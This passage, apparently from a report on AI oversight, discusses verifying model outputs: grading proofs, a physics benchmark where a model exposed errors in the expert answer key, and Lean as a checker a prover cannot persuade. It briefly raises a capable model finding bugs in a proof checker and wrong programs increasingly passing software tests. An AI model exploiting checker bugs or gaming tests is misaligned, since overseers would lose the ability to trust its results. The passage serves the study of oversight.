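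Increasing gpt-oss-20B's reasoning effort from low to high raised its combined score for accepting right steps and rejecting wrong ones from 60 to 71 out of 100. Taking a majority vote among up to 16 low-effort verdicts made almost no difference, probably because low-effort checks tend to miss the same errors.

People can check such proofs, but slowly. Gemini 2.5 Pro took up to 15 minutes to write a solution. A human grader took an average of 90 minutes to mark one, and reviewing the marks took another 63 minutes.

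### When the model corrects the answer key

By late 2026, the best models had overtaken some of the experts who set the tests. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, each of which would typically take a leading expert up to about a day. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which could search the web and run programs, solved 49 of them at an average cost of under $3.

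Astra's score was lower at first because its answers to several more problems disagreed with the answer key. When the researchers went back to the experts, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. After the experts corrected the errors, Astra's answers turned out to be right.

An overseer using the original key would have rejected correct work, and a human reviewer who approved that work would have seemed to miss errors. The disagreements were still useful because they showed the experts which solutions to check again. In this form of oversight, people use the policy's answers to find possible errors, then decide which answer is right. They can't catch a mistake that the model and the expert both make, because nobody has a reason to look, but a shared mistake is unlikely when the answer is a number that is hard to guess.

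Astra solved every problem that any of the other models solved, so they could not have improved its results by solving the problems themselves. Of the 50 problems, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46, Gemini 3.8 Flash 34, and two open models 27 and 21. In the terms used for routing between people and models, the opportunity was zero. Astra could, however, have corrected 15 of Gemini's 16 failures. One run on 50 problems can't establish that this holds generally, and a model that couldn't solve a problem might still have spotted a flaw in another model's solution.

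The kinds of errors fit the earlier pattern. Chandra and colleagues describe Opus's mistakes as subtle. In one, it used starting values from a relevant paper instead of those specified in the question. Some of the weaker models' mistakes would have been obvious to an expert, such as using a formula for five dimensions in a four-dimensional problem. These are the researchers' impressions from reading the answers, so they are weaker evidence than measured detection rates.

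### A checker that the prover can't persuade

In 2025, Pandit and colleagues used a hypothetical proof of the Riemann hypothesis as an ambitious example of an answer that is hard to verify. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, and checking a proof of it means checking every step. AI agents have since solved several well-known open problems in mathematics. Chandra and colleagues mention the "dying percolation conjecture", which says that a random grid of links has no infinite connected cluster at the threshold density above which such clusters appear.

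People don't have to check that proof line by line, because there is a version in Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. Lean's core program accepts a step only if it follows from earlier steps and the axioms by fixed rules.

The checker's reliability doesn't depend on the prover's skill. A stronger model may write a more convincing wrong argument, but that doesn't make Lean more likely to accept it, so the false acceptance rate stays at practically zero as the model improves. Suppose only one in 1,000 of a model's proofs is right. If a human reviewer accepts all the right ones and 1% of the wrong ones, only about 9% of the accepted proofs will be right, compared with all of them for a checker that accepts no wrong ones.

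People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended and that the proof adds no assumptions. For a famous conjecture, this means reading a short statement and its definitions instead of the whole proof. A sufficiently capable model might also find a bug in the checker, which is a good reason to use more than one checker.

OpenAI's release of mathematical results in October 2026 illustrates the benefit of formal proof over ordinary review. The Rundown AI reports that the company revised fourteen manuscripts and withdrew three others the next day, after a sign error undermined one argument and the work that relied on it. A complete formal proof can't contain such an error, because the proof checker would reject the step that depended on the wrong sign.

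Few other tasks have a checker this strong. Programs can have one if someone writes a precise specification and the model proves that the program meets it, though the specification may leave out something the user needs. Some search problems also have one. A computer can confirm that a completed sudoku follows the rules, or that a timetable has no clashes, however the solver found it. Ordinary software tests are weaker because they cover only some inputs, and in Iyengar's experiment a growing share of the wrong programs passed them as the policies improved.

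The numerical answers in *TheoPhysEval* were easy to check only because an expert had already worked them out. Chandra and colleagues point out that a calculation with a checkable answer comes late in research, after someone has chosen a theory and found a worthwhile question to ask of it. No program can certify those choices, so a fallible overseer has to judge them. According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI's researchers still complained about their agents' research judgement.
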